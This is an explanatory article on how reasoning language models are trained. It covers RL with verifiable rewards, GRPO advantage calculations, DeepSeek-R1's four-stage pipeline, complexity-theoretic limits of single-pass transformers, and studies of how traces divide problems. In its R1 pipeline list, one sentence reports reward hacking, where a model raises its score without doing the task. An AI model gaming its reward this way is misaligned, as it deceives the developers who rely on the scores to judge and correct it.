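# How Reasoning Models Learn to Break Problems into Steps, and Why Their Training Needs Answers That Can Be Checked

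## What is a reasoning model, and how is it trained?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem step by step in writing before it gives an answer. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought, and one instance of it a reasoning trace. OpenAI popularised the idea with its model o1 in September 2024. By July 2026, reasoning models were a standard part of new releases, according to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released that month, came with five or six settings for how much effort the model spends on a question. Raschka cautions that "reasoning" refers to the written trace and does not imply that the model reasons as a person does.

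The training has several stages, and the oldest of them has little to do with reasoning.

### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Its units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on training such models, describes the mechanism: from the tokens so far the model predicts the next one, and by repeating this it produces a whole passage. Developers begin by adjusting the model's parameters, which number in the billions or trillions, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. This is pretraining, and its product is a base model. (More loosely, "base model" means a language model as it stands before whatever stage of training is under discussion.)

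A base model has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but it responds to a question by continuing the text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, is given the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Microsoft AI's report on its model MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) likewise says that the early stages of training give broad competence at prediction but do not determine how the model should behave, work through long tasks, or decide how much computation to spend on an answer.

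Adding a line like "Let's think step by step" or a few worked examples to the prompt often leads such a model to produce intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and better answers on complex tasks. To make this more reliable, developers can use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example solutions word by word. The objective is still next-token prediction, so *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) groups pretraining and SFT together as ways to approximate a fixed dataset that comes from outside the model.

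The Chinese company DeepSeek objected to that dependence on outside examples. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that human-written traces are slow to collect, and that a model which copies them cannot do better than the people who wrote them. They used reinforcement learning (RL) instead, in which the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first generated word to the final answer. RL can teach a model a method that nobody wrote down for it, but only if the method first appears in the model's own rollouts. Researchers therefore disagree about whether RL adds abilities or only brings out existing ones.

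### Where the score comes from

RL on language models predates reasoning models. Developers had used it since the early 2020s to train chat assistants to match human preferences. The scores came from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's comparisons of answers. For some questions, developers have little besides human preferences to base a score on. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the textbook's online edition, gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. No single explanation is the correct one, so a scorer has to judge whether a given answer is clear, complete and helpful.

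A model might instead be asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It works through the addition and puts its final number in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting. A short program extracts the number and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Lambert's example for code is a function that should return Fibonacci numbers. A program runs the function and checks that the zeroth number is 0, the first is 1 and the tenth is 55. The reward is usually 1 if the function passes every test and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

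A procedure that decides whether an outcome is correct is called a verifier. The common ones are answer matching and unit tests. Another is the proof checker, a program that confirms every inference in a formally written proof. RL with scores from a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Lambert helped coin the term in the 2024 work on the open model Tülu 3. The group first chose "RL with ground truth rewards", but dropped it because a checking function can confirm a program, or an answer's compliance with precise instructions, even when many different answers would pass.

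An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final result, so a trace that reaches the correct answer, 77, through two errors that cancel out gets the same score of 1 as a trace with no errors. A process reward scores the intermediate steps instead. DeepSeek tried process rewards but left them out of R1's training.

### One update, step by step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best-documented method for using such scores to update the model. In RL, "policy" means the model that produces the attempts. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it a year later to train R1.

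Suppose the problem is the sum of primes, and the model writes eight rollouts. Because it picks each token at random, in proportion to the token's probability, the eight differ. Two end in 77 and six in some other number. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the scoring rule for this case: the reward is 1 if the rollout's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if it is not. The group's rewards are therefore two ones and six zeros. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the rollout did relative to the others in its group:

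advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The exact values depend on the formula used for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. The other common formula divides by seven instead of eight, which gives about +1.62 and −0.54. With either formula, the eight advantages sum to zero.

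More generally, if a share p of the group is correct, a correct rollout gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)), so the rarer result carries more weight per rollout. With one success in a group of eight, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With seven successes, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is exactly 0. The model then learns nothing from the group, although generating it took as much computation as any other. A problem on which every rollout fails is therefore useless for this kind of learning, however much there might be to learn from it, which is one reason developers choose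 the difficulty of their practice problems carefully.

With an outcome reward, *DeepSeekMath* assigns a rollout's advantage to every one of its tokens. Training then updates the parameters to make all the tokens in the two correct rollouts more likely, including any detours or mistakes, and all the tokens in the six wrong ones less likely, including any sound steps. The trace usually holds most of a rollout's tokens, and the update acts on all of them, so Raschka's statement that RLVR does not use the trace for training is right only about the score. Working out which steps of an attempt deserve credit or blame for its result is called credit assignment, and GRPO with an outcome reward does not do this within a single rollout.

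Two devices keep the change small. For each piece of output, GRPO computes the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that wrote it. The quantity that training maximises is, in essence, the average over the group of

min( ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage ) − β × divergence

Clipping keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and a correct rollout whose advantage is 1.73, the first term stops growing at about 2.08 once the ratio passes 1.2, so raising the probability further gains nothing. For a wrong rollout, the incentive to lower the probability ends once the ratio falls to 0.8. Clipping matters because training uses each large batch of rollouts for several updates in a row. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor, it generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions. By the last portion,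 the model being updated differed slightly from the one that had generated the rollouts. The divergence term measures how far the model has moved from a frozen reference copy, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each rollout with a prediction from a value model, a separate network that estimates from a partial attempt how well it will end. The value model is typically about as large as the model in training, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when only the last token receives a score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer preprint version of the paper by Guo and colleagues, adds that long traces increase the difficulty, because the model in training may later revise or contradict what it wrote first. GRPO replaces the value model's prediction with the group average. Its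 advantage is mostly that it needs less memory and computation and is more convenient to use. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a set of maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but came close after careful tuning.

*DeepSeekMath* also defines a version of GRPO with process rewards. A process reward model scores the end of each step, GRPO normalises the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If a three-step solution has normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1, tokens in the first step get an advantage of 0, those in the second −0.5 and those in the third −1. The step that went wrong is therefore penalised most, whereas an outcome reward would give all three steps the same advantage.

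After each update, the model writes new rollouts and the cycle repeats. R1-Zero was trained on 32 questions per step, with 16 rollouts for each question, over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. Lambert says RLVR can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, while SFT on instructions makes one or two passes over its data. R1-Zero had a large set of problems and made only 1.6 passes over it.

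### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Researchers were already rewarding language models for correct answers before 2024. Lambert traces the idea from STaR and TRICE, two methods from 2022 and 2023 that used known answers to encourage chains of thought, to VinePPO, which gave right-or-wrong rewards on maths questions. These methods did not scale as far as later ones, or they improved the model's maths and code but worsened its general performance.

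OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI tested the model on the AIME, a 15-question American exam for strong high-school mathematicians with numerical answers. GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more RL, and also when the finished model used more computation to think. According to OpenAI, o1 had learned through RL to correct its mistakes, to switch approach when one failed, and to break hard steps into simpler ones. The announcement did not explain the algorithm, and OpenAI showed users only a summary of the raw chain of thought, so outsiders could do little to check that account.

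DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with downloadable weights and a paper describing the method. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September. The more instructive half of the paper covers R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT first. DeepSeek used a template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and keeping to the format. The problems for reasoning RL covered maths, programming, multiple-choice science and logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine.

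During training, R1-Zero's pass@1 score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised the AIME score to 86.7%. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, another collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The traces also lengthened to hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. DeepSeek counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

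Guo and colleagues present the growth in response length as the model's own adaptation. The score gains are clear, but the lengthening has other causes as well. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Use of the word "wait" surged at roughly the same time. *OR Else* also cites a later variant of the training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, whose developers found an optimisation bias in the original that can favour longer responses. Probably only some of the extra text is useful, and counting reflective words can't show which parts.

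R1-Zero was an awkward product. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and at general questions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek went through four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand "cold-start" examples. DeepSeek made these largely from R1-Zero's own correct traces, which human annotators and another model rewrote in a more readable, conversational style.
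2. RL on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping the trace in one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning traces that the stage-two model had produced and that had passed a check of the final answer. The other 200,000 covered tasks like writing and translation.
4. A final round of RL that combined verifiers for reasoning problems with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward models' preference scores entered only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use invited reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

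Guo and colleagues report scores after each stage. In the table below, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, Arena-Hard has another model judge answers to open-ended questions, and Codeforces is a programming-contest site with chess-style ratings.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 | 1,444 |
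| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 1,534 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 1,687 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 1,746 |
| R1, final | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 2,029 |

The cold-start examples taught R1 to follow instructions but left its AIME score well below R1-Zero's, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. RL then recovered most of that loss. After all its training stages, R1 scored less than two points above R1-Zero on the AIME, and on a Chinese olympiad it scored lower, 78.8% against 88.1%. The later stages helped more with programming and with making the model usable.

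DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples. These models became strong at reasoning without any RL of their own. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation.

### The pipeline at the end of 2026

Reasoning models are still trained in broadly the same order as R1, but the stages are less distinct. Lambert (2026), in the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes three stages: pretraining, then mid-training together with SFT, then RL. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on the highest-quality text available, which now includes reasoning traces, so a model begins to learn chain-of-thought behaviour before RL starts. Lambert considers this crucial to making RL scale. It also complicates experiments like R1-Zero because, according to the lecture, it is unclear whether a "true base model",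 with minimal chain-of-thought ability, still exists. Practice varies between developers. Microsoft AI, for example, used no model-generated text in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to filter such text out of its sources, then weighted mid-training towards science, maths and code to prepare for RL.

The end of the pipeline has also changed. For several 2026 models, the developer first trains specialists from a shared starting point, each with its own SFT and RL in one domain, and then combines them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). In this method, the student model learns from text it generates itself, with guidance from the specialists, whereas in ordinary distillation it copies text that a teacher wrote. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the method, and Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the later models trained this way. RL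 has also spread from exam-style questions to agentic tasks, in which the model takes actions in a simulated working environment. Developers may now use around a million such environments, and their big runs occupy more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, for weeks at a time.

RL's share of training compute has grown. R1 needed about 147,000 GPU-hours on top of its base model, including R1-Zero and the preparation of the SFT data. Pretraining the base model had taken 2.66 million, so Lambert puts RL at about 5% of pretraining. For Beam, which the company Reflection released in October 2026, the lecture gives about 7.1 million GPU-hours of RL, with more than 100 million rollouts, against fewer than 4.1 million of pretraining, a ratio above 1.7. For Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, the ratio is around 4, but this is an estimate, because the company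 did not say how many GPUs it used for pretraining. GPU-hours somewhat overstate RL's share of the computation performed, because much of an RL run goes into generating rollouts, which uses the hardware less efficiently than pretraining does.

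## Why does writing out steps let a model solve more?

Writing out steps lets a language model compute answers that it could not compute while producing a single token. It also lets training succeed on some tasks where it would otherwise fail. A task can need steps for only one of these reasons, and long addition, the most familiar example of working in steps, is such a task.

To add 4827 and 3596 on paper, a person starts at the right with 7 + 6 = 13, writes 3 and carries 1. Next, 2 + 9 + 1 = 12, so they write 2 and carry 1. Then 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, so they write 4 and carry 1. Finally, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the sum is 8423. Every step takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible cases, which a model can easily memorise. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) describes training text in this style, where each column has one short equation that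 adds the carry and the two digits.

A model that adds two numbers without writing out steps has to begin with the leftmost digit of the answer, before it has written anything about the carries. Memorizing the answers would mean covering 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a small change in the last digit can alter every digit of the answer: 4827 + 5172 is 9999, but 4827 + 5173 is 10000. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) cites an experiment on eight-digit addition in which a model got over 99% right with intermediate calculations and about 35% without. Written steps can also reduce the amount of training data a model needs. When *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) extended a trained model by one digit at a time, the plain format needed more and more examples for each extra digit, while the number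 stayed roughly constant with written steps. It also stayed roughly constant when the model wrote only the answer but started from the units digit, which follows the direction of the carries.

Even so, a model can in principle add two numbers of any length in a single pass. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right sums to 10 or more and every column in between sums to at least 9. The model can check all these conditions at once instead of working out the carries one by one. So writing out the steps of long addition mainly makes the method easier to learn. Some other tasks have no known shortcut like this.

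### What one pass can compute

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, produces each token with one pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can gather information from earlier positions, but only from the output of the layer below. A network with L layers can therefore do at most L rounds of this gathering in sequence. A longer prompt adds parallel work to each layer but doesn't add layers. Writing a token does add sequential work, because the token becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass. A trace of T tokens takes T passes in sequence, and each pass can use the results of the earlier ones.

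Theorists make this precise by comparing a pass with a circuit of logic gates, whose depth is the longest path from an input to the output. They use two classes of problems:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve at a depth that stays constant however long the input is. Each gate may read any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote, which lets them count.
- NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate reads at most two inputs.

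In both TC0 and NC1, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside it is tracking a series of swaps. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) describe five balls and a list of instructions, such as swap balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, and ask where ball 5 ends up. Each instruction is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the five balls, so the task is to multiply a long list of permutations together, which mathematicians call the word problem of the group S5.

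An NC1 circuit solves the problem by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merging the results the same way until one permutation is left. Eight instructions take three rounds and a thousand take ten. Nobody knows how to do it in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the problem is NC1-complete, so any problem in NC1 can be translated into a list of swaps with little computation. If constant-depth circuits could solve the swaps, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

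The claim that a single pass can't track arbitrarily long sequences of swaps depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Most researchers believe this conjecture, but Merrill and colleagues point out that nobody has proved unconditionally that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0.

If the conjecture holds, the limit affects ordinary tasks. Merrill and colleagues show that following a chess game from the start and end squares of each move contains the swap problem, and so does running a program that exchanges the values of variables. Tracking a light switch as it is flipped on and off does not, because the final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a TC0 circuit can determine by counting. The limit concerns what happens as the list grows, since a network with enough layers can solve the problem for a list of any given length.

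### What the written tokens add

How far written steps raise this limit depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory, so little more than with no steps |
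| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the swap problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For the balls, the construction behind the third row has the model write down the arrangement after each swap. To produce the next token, the model fetches the arrangement it just wrote and the next instruction, then looks up the result in a small table. It can do this in one pass, so n swaps take about n tokens.

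A model can simulate a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, in the same way. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. When the model needs the contents of a cell, attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) finds the most recent token that records a write to that cell. Each token thus simulates one step of the machine, so a model that writes t tokens can do whatever a Turing machine does in t steps. Conversely, an ordinary computer can imitate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t in roughly n² + t² operations, so a transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve only problems in P.

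Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture to prove the positive results, but not the limits. They also found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help. *LED* (2026) cites a sharper result that, under one way of storing numbers, a transformer with such short chains stays inside TC0. So in practice, the trace has to grow with the problem. But a polynomial number of steps can still be very large, and Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model that many times is probably intractable.

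### Taking the steps away

In September 2026, He, Fan and colleagues turned this theory into a test of trained models in *Ceiling of a Task*. They define a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that any constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can reach on it. If a model's chain of thought is replaced with text that does not depend on the chain's content, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

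Their main task is a version of the swap problem restricted to the 60 even permutations of five objects, a group called A5. Random guessing is right one time in 60, or 1.67%. If a slightly stronger form of the TC0 conjecture holds, the best accuracy possible in a single pass falls to that figure as the list grows. He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, some to write the running product after every permutation and others to answer in a single pass.

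With the chain, the models got every tested list right, up to 128 permutations long. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained without a chain could track only about 8 permutations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, even though their training supplied the correct running product at every position.

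The single-pass models are better evidence here than the erasing test, which shows that a particular model relies on its chain but not that the task requires one. When He and colleagues ran the erasing test on addition modulo 60, where the ceiling is 100%, accuracy also fell to chance. Single-pass models handled addition modulo 60 at 128 numbers but failed on A5 at the same length, as the theory predicts.

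The theory explains less well why models trained to write only every second product, or fewer, did no better than guessing. Depth is very unlikely to be the reason, since these networks had four layers, enough to combine about 30 permutations in one pass. Training probably failed to find a solution that exists.

The researchers also gave the A5 problem to Qwen3, a family of openly available reasoning models, as a puzzle about rotating an object. With up to 2,048 tokens of thinking, the 32-billion-parameter model named the right final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations, 29% after eight and 4% after sixteen. With filler in place of the trace, no Qwen3 model scored above 3%. The results were similar for addition modulo 60, where He and colleagues had expected erasing the trace to do little harm. They report that they were wrong because the models worked through the list step by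 step instead of using the available shortcut.

The limit on how much competition mathematics a model can solve without written steps is unknown. Replacing the written reasoning, or trace, with filler lowered the accuracy of four reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 AIME. The models still answered between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, and the largest model got the most right. Shuffling the sentences of a trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as deleting the trace.

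A test with shortened traces suggests that sentence order matters so little at that stage because the model is mostly copying a result it has already written. Given only the first half of its trace for each 2024 AIME problem, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the problems correctly, and 38% of the half-traces already contained the right answer. These experiments show that current reasoning models depend heavily on their traces in mathematics, but they can't show how many of the problems a differently trained model could solve in one pass.

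### Steps that make a task learnable

A model can be deep enough to solve a problem in a single pass and still not learn to do so in training. In experiments by He and colleagues, a single-pass model learned to add eight numbers modulo 60 when training supplied the running total at every position. The same kind of model did no better than chance when training supplied only the final total, even though the first result showed that one pass was enough to compute it.

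Wies and colleagues proved that this gap can be exponential. In their main example, the input is a string of d bits, and the task is to decide whether the number of 1s in a particular half of the positions is odd or even, a property called parity. The learner is not told which positions matter, and with 32 bits there are about 601 million possible sets of 16. The search is hard because a learner with 15 of the 16 positions right and one wrong still answers correctly exactly half the time, the same as a coin toss. Training works by small improvements, but here accuracy doesn't improve until the whole set is right.

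Intermediate answers break the search into small pieces. Wies and colleagues pair up the relevant positions and train the model on the parity of each pair, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the whole set. The label for a pair depends on only two of the 32 bits, so there are only 496 candidates. Each later label combines two earlier ones. With these labels, the model can learn the task in a number of updates that is polynomial in d, whereas without them its error stays close to one half unless the number of updates is exponential in d.

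During training the learner receives the correct earlier results, but at test time it must use its own, so mistakes could build up. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. The example with 16 relevant positions has 15 steps, so if each step has an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most 1.5%.

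They extend the result to every problem in P by laying out the computation as a circuit and using each gate's output as an intermediate label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some of these problems from final answers alone. The proof that learning succeeds covers a simple recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, and the parity lower bound applies to one form of gradient descent. An experiment suggests that the gap also exists outside the settings the proofs cover. A transformer the size of BERT-base, a well-known language model from 2018, learned the 32-bit task easily with intermediate labels but learned nothing in over two million updates without them.

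Written steps can help a model learn a task even if it later solves the task without them. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a parity task with written steps and keep solving it as the trainer removes the steps one at a time. The model ends up computing the parity directly, which is computationally hard to learn from the start. In related experiments, models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of input as more steps were removed. The method cannot work for every problem, because the depth limit on the swap problem applies to any single-pass model, including one that learned from written steps.

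### Steps that connect separate facts

Parity is an artificial task, and the structure of ordinary questions is rarely so well hidden. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives a reason why steps help with more everyday questions. Suppose someone asks about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages give both facts together. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two associations it has learned well instead of one that rarely appeared in its training data.

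In terms of probability, let A be the known fact, C the one in question and B the link between them. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Say that B is true 90% of the time when A is, and that C is true 90% of the time when B is true and 10% when it is not. The chance of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A model that has never met A and C together tends to fall back on how common C is overall, which might be 50%. Prystawski and colleagues proved that in a simple chain of variables, with training data that contains only neighbouring pairs, going through the links gives a less biased estimate than answering directly.

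They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables with random connections. Each training example listed a few variables from one neighbourhood, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. At test time the model had to estimate one member of such a pair from the other. It did significantly better when it first generated the values of the variables connecting the two. Generating irrelevant variables did not help. The model did about as well when it chose the intermediate variables itself as when the researchers chose the ideal ones.

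The benefit of writing out steps depended on the data. When each example contained nearly all the variables, steps made no substantial difference. When the examples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the model had no reliable relationships to combine. Direct answers were already almost perfect for pairs that had often appeared together in local training data. Steps should therefore help most with questions that connect topics people seldom write about together. But the artificial worlds were far simpler than natural language, so the size of the effect in real models is uncertain.

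### Where the steps come from

In most of this work, the researchers already knew which steps to write. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that suitable transformer parameters exist, but note that training may not find them. Wies and colleagues supplied the correct result of every sub-task and left open whether a few such labels would be enough. Experiments by He and colleagues on the A5 problem did use reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, but this followed 3,000 updates of supervised training on the correct chain.

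The models of Prystawski and colleagues came closest to finding their own steps. When trained on local data, they chose variables that fully accounted for the link between the two facts 70% of the time, compared with 34% when the data grouped unrelated variables. But they chose each step from 100 named variables, and the training data already grouped the useful ones together. In a hard mathematics problem, the model has no such list, and an outcome reward doesn't label the intermediate steps.

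## How do reasoning models divide a problem in practice?

A reasoning model usually divides a problem within one long trace. Plans, calculations and revisions follow one another without clear boundaries, so researchers have to infer the parts from the text. The model can also write out the parts as separate tasks and give each one to a new model call, which makes the division explicit.

### The sentences of a trace

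*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) follows a model as it works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates 20, at four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, with no zero in front. In its thirteenth sentence, the model starts converting the number to decimal instead. It gets 419,430, works out that this number needs 19 binary digits, and notes the conflict with its earlier 20. It then checks both conversions and finds that the 20 included a leading zero, which doesn't count.

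The model divided the problem into a conversion to decimal and a conversion to binary, but it did not start with a full list of parts. It added the checks only when two answers disagreed.

To compare many traces, Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort sentences into eight categories. The examples below come from an imagined trace about the area of a circle with radius 5.

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
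|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the question | We need the circle's area |
| Plan generation | Gives the next thing to do | Apply the area formula |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls something without calculating | A = πr² |
| Active computation | Does algebra or arithmetic | π × 5² = 25π |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, or backtracks | Wait, that may be wrong |
| Result consolidation | Gathers intermediate results | So the area is 25π, about 78.5 |
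| Self-checking | Verifies an earlier step | Check: 5² is 25, so 25π is right |
| Final answer emission | Gives the answer | The answer is 25π |

The traces came from one of the smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output, and they averaged 144 sentences. Calculation made up about a third of the sentences, recalled facts a fifth, plans 15.5% and uncertainty 14%.

How often a category of sentence appears is weak evidence of how much it affects the answer. An older way to measure that effect is to interrupt the model after each sentence, make it answer immediately, and see how much its answer changes from one sentence to the next. By this measure, calculations matter most. But the measure may understate the effect of plans, because a calculation can follow almost inevitably from a plan the model wrote much earlier, and a model interrupted right after writing a plan has had no chance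 to carry it out.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore cut the trace just before a sentence and had the model continue from there to a final answer 100 times. They did the same with the sentence left in place, and compared the two sets of answers. They discarded continuations that began with a sentence that meant much the same as the original, since these could not show what happens without it. They measured the sentence's importance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose that 40% of continuations reach 19 and 60% reach 20 without the sentence, but 90% reach 19 and 10% reach 20 with it. The divergence is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.75.

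Plans and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking, had more influence than recalled facts or calculations. In the binary-digits trace, the share of continuations that ended correctly fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model changed its method. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

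The sample was small, with one right and one wrong trace for each of ten competition problems. The researchers also chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a change of plan can easily change whether the answer is right. Hardly any sentence could make much difference on a problem that the model nearly always solves.

### How steps depend on one another

Plans matter partly because later steps carry them out. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) maps these connections by drawing an arrow from each step to the later steps that use it or respond to it. One of the 14 types of arrow, "decompose", leads from a broad plan to a narrower plan or a single case. Others lead from a plan to the step that executes it, from a result to a plan for checking it, or from a plan to an alternative that replaces it. The team annotated 31 traces by hand, then used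 Google's Gemini models to annotate 1,260 more. These came from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones, working on competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics.

Each step had between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming arrows on average, whether the traces had about 30 steps or more than 450, so even a long trace consists mostly of steps that draw on only one or two earlier ones. The reasoning models also had very similar patterns of steps and arrows. By one measure, the difference between the ordinary models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B was about eight times the difference between their reasoning counterparts, R1 and QwQ.

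The reasoning models checked their work more often along the way than at the end. They made about 19 local checks per trace and about six checks of a complete answer. In a local check, the model re-examines a recent step and may fix it within the next few steps. When a local check led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% before the correction to 84% after it.

Many of the remaining errors did no harm. Of the wrong steps in the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because they were part of an approach the model abandoned. Another 6.0% contributed to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. These percentages are approximate, because Gemini models both drew the arrows and judged the steps. Against the hand-made annotations, the best automatic arrows had an F1 score of 0.65. F1 accounts for both missed and spurious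 items, and a perfect score is 1. On 30 traces where people corrected Gemini's annotations instead of starting from scratch, the score was 0.87.

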